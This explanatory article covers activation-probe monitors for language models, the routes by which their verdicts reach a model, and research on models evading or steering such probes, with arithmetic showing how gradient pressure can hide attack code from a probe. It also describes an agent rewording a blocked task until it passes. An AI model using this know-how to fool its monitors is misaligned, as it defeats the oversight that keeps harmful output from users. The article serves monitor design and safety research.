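# Channels through which a model could learn about or adapt to its activation monitor

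## What an activation monitor is, and how its verdicts can reach the model

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads them while the model works and raises an alarm when they indicate something its builders want to catch, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, a deceptive answer, or a program that cheats on its tests. Its appeal over a monitor that reads only text is that text is easy to disguise. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) write in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* that a model could get past a text monitor by writing innocuous reasoning, but to get past an activation monitor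 it would have to control what its internal representations encode.

The alarm goes to the software around the model, and the model's computation does not depend on it. But the software may respond to the alarm by cutting off a reply, printing a score into the conversation, leaving an example out of a training set or lowering a reward. Each of these actions affects either what the model reads next or how its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) change in training, so each can pass information about the monitor back to the model.

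### From activations to an alarm

The simplest classifier of this kind is a linear probe. At one chosen layer, often near the middle of the model, every token has an activation vector z. The probe consists of a second vector w, of the same length, and a single number b. It multiplies z and w entry by entry, adds up the products, adds b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t):

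score = σ(w·z + b)

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If w = (1, 0), b = −1 and the activation is z = (3, 1), then w·z = 1×3 + 0×1 = 3, adding b gives 2, and the score is σ(2) ≈ 0.88. The probe gives the second entry of z a weight of zero, so whatever the model stores there has no effect on the score.

To find w and b, builders run the model over texts already labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. A text has many tokens, so the probe must combine them into one score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this: a plain average over tokens, a learned weighted average, or a maximum, which keeps a long harmless prompt from diluting the score of a short harmful passage.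 Its findings informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models. Probes are attractive in large part because they need little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds only a small calculation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use about a million times less compute than language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

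A probe becomes a monitor when someone adds an alarm threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the activation (3, 1) sets off the alarm, while a harmless text with activation (0, 1) scores σ(−1) = 0.27 and passes. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones. The share of harmless cases that the monitor flags is its false positive rate.

Researchers use the AUROC to judge the probe without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. With its threshold set at 0.5, the probe catches two of the three harmful texts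 and flags one of the three harmless ones.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many of the cases it should flag. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Their preferred probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on development data. But at a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless cases, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. They concluded that such a probe should not trigger action against users on its own, but could serve as a first filter whose flags trigger a closer check, because a false alarm would then only use some extra computing. Later training can also steer the model toward bad text that the probe already scored too low when it was deployed.

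### Learning about a monitor and adapting to it

One way a model can respond to its monitor is to learn about it within a conversation, while its weights stay fixed. If replies on one subject keep breaking off, or if a number after each reply rises with certain wordings, the model can pick up the pattern and use it, as it uses any other pattern in its context. What it has learned is held only in the text of that conversation and is lost when that text is gone. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), which reports an early experiment of this type, contrasts the model with human subjects. The model relied on in-context learning alone, with no change to its parameters, whereas people who learn to regulate their own brain activity usually train for hours or days, long enough for their synapses to change.

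A model adapts to its monitor through changes to its weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve whatever quantity the developers have chosen to optimise. If that quantity includes a probe's score, training will favour weights that produce low scores, whether or not the model represents the probe's existence. The changed weights persist into every later conversation.

This is why Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use "circumvention" rather than the more common "obfuscation" in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire. "Obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal, and they prefer not to ascribe intentions to an algorithm that minimizes a loss. An experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, supports their caution. Training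 taught the model to evade the probe even though it answered without any written reasoning and so could not write out a plan to do so.

A developer can limit what a model learns about its monitor in context by keeping quiet about the monitor and keeping its verdicts out of the conversation. This secrecy does nothing to prevent adaptation, because a model can adapt to a monitor without knowing anything about it.

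### Four channels

The most familiar channel is the visible refusal, in which the monitor fires and the surrounding system blocks the request or stops the reply partway. For the Claude models, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that the developer's application then receives a stop reason of "refusal", a policy category such as "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic calls the detectors "streaming classifiers" and does not specify there whether they read activations or text, but the route would be the same. The model learns of the block only if some trace of it remains in the conversation that the application sends next, and Anthropic instructs developers to remove or rephrase the offending turn or to clear the history. During use, the model can therefore learn roughly whether a block occurred and under which policy category, and its weights do not change.

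Placing scores in the prompt gives the model much more information. In the experiments of Baldelli and colleagues, the model produces a sentence, software computes a score from the activations on that sentence, and the next user message reports the score as a rounded number. This repeats for 20 or 30 turns, with the model instructed to push the score up or down. The weights again stay fixed. A score that moves as instructed does not prove that the model controls its activations, because the model may have worked out from the conversation which sentences score high. To separate the two possibilities, the experimenters also fixed the sentence in advance, so that only the model's processing of it could change.

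Filtering applies the monitor's verdict during training rather than in the conversation. The monitor scores candidate training examples, and the developers leave out the flagged ones. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, do this during reinforcement learning. When a probe judges that a response goes on padding its reasoning after the answer is settled, the response earns no reward and contributes no update of its own. The model never receives the probe's score; the verdict reaches it only by keeping some kinds of text out of the updates. This can still shape the model's behaviour, because the bad examples left in the training set are the ones the probe missed.

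A shaped reward is the most direct of the four channels. The probe's score goes into the reward itself, either as a penalty or as the main component. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) uses probes to grade how well a model corrects its own false claims, then uses those grades to update the model's weights. The probe's score therefore affects whether each response the model produces in training becomes more or less likely.

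Real systems can combine channels. In Prasad and colleagues' design, a probe flags a doubtful claim, and the software then asks the model, in a separate context, to maintain, retract or correct it. The model therefore receives the flag as text, and then receives the grade for its reply as reward.

### How a reward changes the weights

Most of the relevant training experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, set it out as they used it to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each question the model writes a group of complete responses, called rollouts; in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero there were 16. Each rollout receives a reward, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then computes each rollout's advantage,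 which measures how it did compared with its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally, it changes the weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It limits the change by capping the credit for shifting any rollout's probability in one update and by penalizing drift from a reference version of the model.

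In a group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a monitor flags the first correct rollout and subtracts 1 from its reward, the rewards become 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 and −0.58. Training then pushes against the flagged rollout, even though it was correct, and pushes harder towards the correct rollout that was not flagged.

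Parekh and Goyal's filtering method gives a slightly different result for the same group. It sets the flagged rollout's reward to zero before computing the group mean, then sets that rollout's advantage to zero too, so the four advantages are 0, +1.73, −0.58 and −0.58. The update no longer pushes directly against the flagged text, but the other correct rollout still gets the enlarged push. Even a filter that drops a rollout can therefore pass a signal through the rest of its group.

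Because advantages are relative, a verdict has an effect only when it differs between rollouts for the same question. *RePO* (2025) notes that when every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the optimisation signal disappears. A penalty that falls equally on all four rollouts likewise cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. The pressure on a probe therefore comes from differences in its scores, such as 0.88 for one response and 0.73 for another.

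### The two parts of a penalty's gradient

Optimisation pressure against the probe means training that favours whatever lowers the probe's score, whether or not behaviour improves. A little calculus shows where it comes from. Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces the text y, and s(y) for the probe's score on that text. The expected penalty is the sum of π(y)·s(y) over all possible texts. If the probe reads the activations of the model in training, both factors depend on the weights. The gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change of weights raises the penalty fastest, then has two parts by the product rule:

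gradient of expected penalty = E[ s(y) · ∇ log π(y) ] + E[ ∇ s(y) ]

Here E is the average over texts the model writes, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Training moves the weights against this gradient to reduce the penalty. Fel and colleagues derive a more general version, with a score at every token and a discount for later tokens, but it splits in the same way.

The part with ∇ log π(y), the text term, changes which texts the model writes. It treats each score as a constant and makes high-scoring texts less probable. An ordinary GRPO penalty uses only this term, because GRPO doesn't differentiate the reward with respect to the activations. The part with ∇ s(y), the activation term, holds the text fixed and changes the activations behind it so that they score lower. "Gradient through the probe" means keeping this term in training.

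In the two-entry example, suppose a user asks for attack code and the model writes it, with activation (3, 1) and score 0.88. A refusal to the same request would have activation (0, 1) and score 0.27. The text term shifts probability from the attack code to the refusal, as the developers hoped. The slope of the score with respect to the activation is s(1 − s)·w, or about 0.88 × 0.12 × (1, 0) = (0.11, 0), so the activation term changes the model's weights to lower the first entry. If that entry falls from 3 to 0, the probe scores exactly the same attack code at 0.27, well under the threshold, and the user receives it without the monitor flagging it.

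That slope is zero in the second entry, because w is zero there. If the rest of the model still needs to represent that it is writing attack code, perhaps to write it well, the ordinary task reward can rebuild the information in that entry, and the activation may end up at (0, 4). Fel and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a small linear network. They block the direction in which the network encodes an unwanted feature and let training continue. The old encoding receives no further gradient and stays where it was, while a new one immediately starts to grow in the unblocked directions, at an initial speed proportional to how much the feature helps the prediction. The new encoding grows because training adjusts the weights in directions that reduce the error, so no part of the network has to look for a way around the block.

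Developers can remove the activation term by detaching the score, which means adding a line of code that makes the training software treat the score as a constant. This closes the direct route, but some pressure remains because, as Fel and colleagues stress, detaching the score does not freeze the model that the probe reads. Imagine two wordings of the same attack code, one with activation (3, 1) and score 0.88, the other with (2, 1) and score 0.73. The penalty is smaller for the second wording, so training makes it more common. Training does this by changing weights that also compute the activations. After the update the first wording may sit at (2.6, 1) and score 0.83, although no term in the calculation directly rewarded that change. A single update could as easily have raised the score, but over many updates training strengthens the internal computations that led to low-scoring rollouts,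 including the activations under the probe. How far this goes in practice is disputed. Fel and colleagues saw the original probe degrade badly only when they kept the activation term, while Wong and colleagues found that penalties without that term were enough to teach evasion.

A stricter remedy is to have the probe read a frozen copy, an earlier version of the model that training no longer updates. The live model writes the text, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. The attack code then scores 0.88 on both the first and last days of training, because changes to the live model don't affect the copy. Only the text term is left, so the live model can lower the score only by writing different text. Parekh and Goyal use this method, as do Prasad and colleagues during training. It requires an extra pass through a second model. It also gives limited protection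 to a monitor that later runs on the live model in use, because that monitor must read the live model's activations. The frozen copy keeps those activations out of the reward, but they can still change during training.

### Telling the kinds of evasion apart

A falling probe score can mean that the model behaves better, that it has found texts the probe misjudges, or that its activations have moved. Wong and colleagues name the two bad outcomes. Semantic evasion exploits errors that the probe made before training began. In the running example, some unusual way of writing the attack code might have had the activation (0.5, 1) from the start, with a score of 0.38. If training steers the model towards that style, the probe stops raising the alarm, even though any given text still produces the same activations. A frozen copy doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake. Representation evasion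 is a learned change in the activations that lowers the score for the same text, as when the attack code moved from (3, 1) to (0, 4).

Experimenters can measure both kinds of evasion if they keep the starting model. They run the trained model's texts through the starting model and apply the probe there. Bad texts that still pass suggest semantic evasion. To measure representation drift, they subtract the probe's score on the starting model's activations from its score on the trained model's activations for the same text. For the attack code, the drift is 0.27 − 0.88 = −0.61, and a clearly negative value like this indicates representation evasion. Wong and colleagues consider representation evasion more worrying because other tools that read the model's internals may fail along with the probe, and the text would not reveal this.

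Finding out whether training removed the information or only moved it requires a second probe. The original probe, with w = (1, 0) and b = −1, now gives 0.27 to both the attack code at (0, 4) and the refusal at (0, 1), so it cannot distinguish them. A probe refitted on the trained model's activations could have w = (0, 1) and b = −2. It would score the attack code at σ(2) = 0.88 and the refusal at σ(−1) = 0.27, the same separation that the original probe had before training.

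Fel and colleagues extend this into a series of five tests. They reuse the original linear probe, refit a linear probe, try a nonlinear one at the same layer, move to another layer, and finally give the input or output to a different model. Success on the last test is not evidence of what the trained model still encodes, because the other model may supply the knowledge itself. Success with a refitted linear probe shows that the concept is still there in an easily readable form. But the monitor already in use keeps its old w and b until someone notices the failure, gathers new labelled examples from the changed model and trains a replacement.

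## Visible refusals: blocked requests in Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic both run probes on live traffic to detect attempts to misuse their models. A flag can block a request or cut off a reply.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate security work. The probe takes one activation vector per token from a layer halfway through the model, and a small neural network turns each vector into a shorter one, y.

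An attention probe then combines the tokens by a learned weighted average. It has several "heads", each with two learned vectors. The query q determines how much a token counts, and the value v determines what the token contributes:

head score = Σ exp(q·y) (v·y) / Σ exp(q·y)

Both sums run over all tokens in the prompt, and the probe adds up the scores of its heads.

Averages of this kind fail on very long prompts, and Gemini accepts about a million tokens. Suppose one head has q·y = 5 and v·y = 4 for a single harmful token, and q·y = 0 and v·y = −1 for every harmless token. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the harmful token has a weight of e^5, or about 148, the other tokens have a combined weight of 99, and the head's score is 2.0. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the other tokens have a combined weight of 99,999 and the score falls to −0.99, so the probe rates the prompt as safe even though the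 request is just as harmful.

The MultiMax probe drops the weights and takes each head's highest value anywhere in the prompt:

score = Σ over heads of max(v·y)

In the example this gives 4 at either length. But in a million harmless tokens, a few stray high values are enough to raise a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tried a compromise that takes the highest attention-weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. A stray token then has to outweigh its neighbours, while a harmful passage of ten tokens keeps its full score. They chose this rolling-window design for their further tests.

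| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 1.05% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 0.3% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.3% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 0.3% |

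All four probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much.

The rolling-window probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier, so it makes sense to use the probe first and the language model only in doubtful cases. This arrangement, called a cascade, has two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. When the probe deferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

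The rolling-window probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of a set of disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues do not think their techniques do much against attackers who adapt to the defence.

The main text of the paper does not specify which of these designs Google now runs on the public versions of Gemini. It also does not specify what happens after a flag, except that the system can respond with some mitigation instead of letting the model continue. The tested probes read only the prompt, so a block based on them could come before Gemini had written anything.

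### Anthropic's two-stage system

A second system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores the prompt and reply together and updates the score with each token Claude writes. The probe is linear and joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before multiplying by its weights. In tests on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks got past the all-layer probe, and probes on fewer layers did worse.

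Such a probe has to score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same innocent question. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 0.5, since half of its examples are labelled "harmful". The researchers avoid this by weighting each token's error by the exponential of the probe's raw score, the number that goes into the sigmoid. A token with a raw score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with −3, so the probe can give the opening a low score with little effect on the training loss. They also average the raw scores over 16 tokens so that a single spike doesn't stop a reply.

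If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the text. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4. The result is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, which the sigmoid turns into 0.33. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, Claude's reply would continue, even though the probe alone would give a score of 0.88.

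Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a new system normally scores real requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and 0.05% of all traffic ended in a flag. Anthropic's first published system of this type had refused 0.38%. Two intermediate systems without a probe refused slightly less than the new one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, so the probe's clearest advantage is that it saves computation. The new system needs about an eighth as much computation as the more efficient of those two. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the computational overhead at roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first system.

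The evidence on detection is weaker. People paid to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 on average, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the bounties and half of the questions between the two campaigns. The new system is probably harder to break, but one vulnerability is too little data to show by how much.

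### Where a block goes

Anthropic's developer documentation never attributes a particular block to a probe, but the path back to the model is the same for any detector.

A developer's program sends Claude the conversation so far as a list of messages. The API, the interface through which programs use the model, returns the reply's content and some fields describing it. After a block, these fields include the "refusal" stop reason, a policy category and an explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for other violations. When a refusal fits no named category, the category and explanation are both empty. Earlier Anthropic documentation shows only the stop reason, so a block now returns more information than it once did.

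The program receives the refusal category, and Claude reads only what the program sends with the next request. In Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the sample code for agents (programs that let the model work through a task in many steps) copies the reply's content into the message list but leaves out the stop reason. A developer who follows this pattern doesn't pass the category to Claude.

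A block can still leave a trace in the content. The content is empty if the block comes before any output, but it holds an unfinished answer if the block comes partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished answer and warns that continuing without resetting the conversation will lead to further refusals. If a program keeps it, Claude's context may contain one of its own replies that breaks off mid-sentence with no reason given.

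An agent program can give the model much more information. Suppose a main model delegates a security review to a second copy of Claude, and a classifier blocks the second copy. The program might stop there, like the sample code in Anthropic's *Stop reasons*, which prints a notice for the developer and returns nothing. Or it might report the failure to the main model as the result of the delegated task, with the category "cyber" attached. The main model's context then shows which task led to a block and under which policy. The model can drop the task, inform the user or try another wording. If the program reports the outcome each time, the conversation becomes a record of which requests pass and which are blocked.

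A different model often takes over after a block. Developers can have the API rerun a refused request on another Claude model, and the reply then contains a "fallback" entry that records the refusal and its category. The program has to send this entry back in the same position on the next turn, so the category becomes part of the message list. Anthropic says the API uses the entry's position to validate the reasoning around it, but does not specify whether any model reads the entry as text. For about an hour afterwards, requests in that conversation normally go straight to the fallback model, so the blocked model usually has no part in what follows. Anthropic's own apps switch models in a similar way and show the user a notice, according to a company statement quoted by Constellation Research.

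Claude can also refuse by itself, without a system block. Anthropic lists these refusals separately, as standard text responses. The model writes the refusal, which stays in the conversation like any other reply. Such a refusal comes from the model's weights and provides no information about a monitor. A system block, by contrast, can interrupt a reply in which the model was complying.

Some interventions are harder to detect than a blocked request. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that made the model less effective at requests about building frontier language models. No stop reason indicated that the safeguard had made an answer worse. Within days, Anthropic replaced it with a fallback to an Opus model.

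### How much a block reveals

Information theory gives an upper limit on what a model could learn from blocks if it saw every one of them. An event with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits of information, where one bit is the result of a fair coin toss. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of exchanges. A flag then carries −log₂(0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits, and an exchange that passes carries −log₂(0.99) ≈ 0.015 bits. The average exchange carries

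0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits

Flags are rare, so each one carries a lot of information, but the average exchange carries little. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's system, a flag carries about 11 bits and the average exchange only 0.006 bits. Naming one of five equally common categories would add 2.3 bits to each flag.

Not all of this information is about the monitor. If a user asks outright for malware and the system blocks the request, the model could have predicted the outcome, so it learns almost nothing about where the threshold lies. An agent that keeps retrying a borderline task can learn much more. If each attempt has an even chance of being blocked, each outcome carries one bit, about twelve times the average for ordinary traffic at a 1% flag rate. Twenty attempts could then yield up to 20 bits about which wordings the system allows. A yes-or-no outcome can carry at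 most one bit on average, while a model that is shown a numerical score, as in the neurofeedback experiments, can receive several bits per turn.

Developers can make such retries expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before the model produces any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge applies to three of the five categories, not including cyber harm, because Anthropic measures few false alarms in those three.

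A cascade also hides most of the probe's decisions. Anthropic's probe escalated roughly 5,500 in 100,000 exchanges, and about 5,450 of those passed the second stage. In normal operation, these would look the same to the user as exchanges the probe had never flagged. Someone who recorded every block would learn about the combined decision of two classifiers, and only indirectly about the probe.

### When flagged conversations become training data

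Blocking requests does not in itself train the model against its monitor, because a deployed model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Training can push the model to evade the monitor only if developers include transcripts affected by blocks in a later training run, and the strength of that push depends on how they use those transcripts.

The agent that received "cyber" as the result of a delegated task reworded the task and got it through. Training a model to imitate that transcript would make the successful rewording more likely after a similar message. The monitor's verdict would then have determined which text the model learns from, even though the training objective includes no probe score. Giving flagged replies a low reward would strengthen this effect.

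Leaving flagged conversations out of the training set has a milder effect. If 10,000 conversations include 100 harmful replies and the monitor flags 80 of them, removing those 80 still leaves the 20 that the monitor missed. The ProFIL experiments apply such a filter to a model's own samples during reinforcement learning.

Developers can also use flagged conversations to train the monitor, which changes the classifier's weights but not the model's. This is the use that Anthropic describes most clearly. For its consumer products, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its ability to detect violations, including by training models for its Safeguards team. Similarly, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* states that after someone reported a way around Claude Fable 5's protections, the company trained an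 improved safety classifier to block the behaviour.

Anthropic's privacy policy is less specific. According to the copy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, the company will use flagged conversations for "model improvement" even if the user has opted out of training, to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or advance safety research. This would cover training a classifier, but it does not rule out training Claude. An older Anthropic statement, *Data input controls and audit*, gives a retention period of up to two years for flagged prompts and seven years for the classifiers' scores. Holding both would let Anthropic match scores to prompts long after the prompts were flagged, though nothing in these documents indicates that it trains Claude on such pairs.

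Anthropic's promises about business customers went further. From June 2026 it required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, even for organisations that previously had zero-retention agreements. It did so because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's assurance that it would not train new Claude models on this data. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The promise not to train matters less for customers whose conversations Anthropic never stores, because those conversations can't enter a training set.

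Google's published account covers only how the probes were trained. Kramár and colleagues used samples of real user traffic, with personal information removed, as examples of harmless prompts. They don't say whether Google may later train Gemini on conversations that a probe flags.

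## Probe scores shown to the model: the neurofeedback experiments

In a human neurofeedback experiment, a volunteer lies in a brain scanner and watches a circle on a screen. Software turns the volunteer's brain activity into a score and draws a larger circle when the score is higher. The volunteer doesn't know what the score measures but can learn with practice to enlarge the circle. Researchers have adapted this procedure to language models. They keep the model's weights fixed, compute a score from its activations, write the score into the conversation, and ask the model either to predict the score or to change it.

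A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can carry up to log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits, far more than a visible refusal. Most practical uses of a probe would require less information. For example, a system that asks the model to correct a doubtful claim, as in Goodfire's hallucination training, only needs to tell the model that the claim was flagged. The experiments therefore test what a model could do under unusually easy conditions.

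### Labelled examples

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, May 2025) introduced the method. The researchers took 1,200 short first-person sentences describing morally acceptable or unacceptable acts. They used half to find directions in the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, and the other half for the experiments. A direction is a vector w like the one in a linear probe. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the activations over its tokens, took the dot product of the average with w, and assigned the label 1 if the result was above the median and 0 if below. With w = (1, 0) and a median of 1.5, a sentence with average activation (3, 1) gets the label 1, and a sentence with (0, 1) gets the label 0.

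The model then saw up to 256 sentences with their labels and performed one of three tasks. In the reporting task, it predicted the label of a new sentence. In the explicit control task, it had to imitate one of the labels by writing its own sentence, and the researchers measured its activations on that sentence. In the implicit control task, the model received the same instruction, but the software inserted a randomly chosen sentence as its reply.

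The researchers measured control with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average activation under "imitate 1" and under "imitate 0", divided by the standard deviation within each group. For example, averages of 2 and 1 with a standard deviation of 2 give d = 0.5. They also swapped the two labels in half of the runs so that a general reaction to the digit 1 would not be mistaken for control.

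Performance improved with the number of examples and depended heavily on the direction. The easiest direction was the one that best separated moral from immoral sentences, and accuracy at reporting its labels rose quickly and then levelled off. The other directions were principal components, which are ranked by how much the activations vary along them from sentence to sentence. The model reported and controlled the high-ranking components better than the low-ranking ones. To measure how precise the control was, Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on the intended direction by the average effect on all the directions they measured. The ratio was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512. They inferred that the model could control between 32 and 128 dimensions, a small part of an activation space with thousands.

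Explicit control was much stronger than implicit control and grew with model size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model could push its activations beyond their usual range by writing suitable sentences.

### What the text alone reveals

Explicit control is strong because the model can choose what it writes about. If the examples labelled 1 describe kind acts, a model told to imitate label 1 can write about another kind act, and its activations will score high because the sentence is about kindness. The model can do this without access to its own activations, and a morality probe that gives the sentence a high score is working correctly.

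Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found the same weakness in the reporting task. They shuffled the moral labels before fitting the probe, so the resulting direction no longer tracked the sentences' meaning but was still a definite function of the activations. The model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always naming the more common label. For the principal components, they trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the model processes them in context. These classifiers matched or beat the model's predictions. The original accuracy therefore did not require access to activations, although a model might still have access to some directions and fail on an arbitrary one.

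Implicit control is harder to explain this way, since the model did not choose the words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) points out that after seeing the examples and the instruction, the model may already be preparing a kind sentence when the software inserts a different one. The activations on the inserted words could then partly reflect the sentence the model was about to write. The score would change even though the text was fixed, but only because the examples had shown the model what kind of text scores well.

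### One sentence for fifty turns

In September 2026 Aoki and colleagues published an experiment designed to remove these clues. They wanted the score to depend on something to which the model has privileged access, meaning that the model can work it out because its internal states encode it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output cannot reliably do so. Similarly, a person feels hunger directly, while others have to infer it from behaviour.

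The researchers told the model to write the same sentence on each of 50 turns and to maximise a score that appeared after each reply, without explaining what the score measured. The score came from a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth, at one of five layers. They tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion, on about 250 sentences for each property.

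In one version, the score was 100 times the probability that the probe assigned to a label such as "positive". In a second, it was 100 minus that number, so the model should have made its activations more negative. In a third, it was random. A model that controlled its activations would push them in opposite directions in the first two versions. For sentiment at the middle layer, the probe's output rose in all three. Without the reversed and random versions, this rise would have looked like successful control.

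Aoki and colleagues then tested whether the probe's final output was higher when the score rewarded it than when the score was reversed. They ran the same test on the model's own verdict on the sentence, such as "positive" or "negative". After correction for multiple testing, 45 of 120 tests were significant: 24 of the 60 on the probe's output and 21 of the 60 on the verdicts. Sentiment accounted for 24 of the 45 and truth for only 8. Qwen3-8B had 19 significant results in 30 tests, but the larger Qwen3-32B had 6. In some settings the activations moved against the reward, including at four of the five layers for Qwen3-32B on moral sentences.

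All the effects were small, with d below 0.5. At d = 0.5, two bell-shaped sets of scores overlap by about 80%. When the researchers repeated the experiment and told the models that the score came from a probe on their activations, 38 tests were significant instead of 45, so not knowing the score's origin probably wasn't what limited the models' performance.

The cluster of positive results for sentiment may be an effect of praise rather than control. Once the probe's output has drifted upward, the model receives high scores in the version that rewards positivity and low scores in the reversed version. High scores are a form of praise, and repeated praise may make the activations more positive without any attempt by the model to influence them. Comparing the two versions cannot rule this out.

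### A second writer of similar skill

Aoki and colleagues showed that control is weak when the text is fixed, but they did not directly show that models in the earlier study had succeeded by choosing suitable text. Baldelli and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by separating the model that writes the sentences (the "writer") from the model whose activations produce the score (the "subject").

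Five models each served as writer and as subject in every pairing, including with themselves. An outside writer gets the same conversation and scores as the subject would, but has no access to the subject's activations. If access to its own activations helps a model choose sentences, the model should move its own score further than an equally skilled outside writer can.

The researchers used 42 scores and designed most of them to be hard to guess from the wording. Some came from the part of the activations that a separate language model could not reconstruct from the sentence. Others measured how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. The researchers rescaled all the scores so that a typical sentence scored 50 and the middle 98% of sentences spanned 100 points. Each session lasted 20 turns and included an instruction to raise or lower the score. Each also had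 a matching session with random scores. The experiment took 168,000 sessions.

Since no two models write equally well, Baldelli and colleagues estimated what an equally skilled outsider would achieve. They fitted a simple sum to the pairs in which writer and subject were different models:

expected effect = average effect + writer's skill + subject's susceptibility

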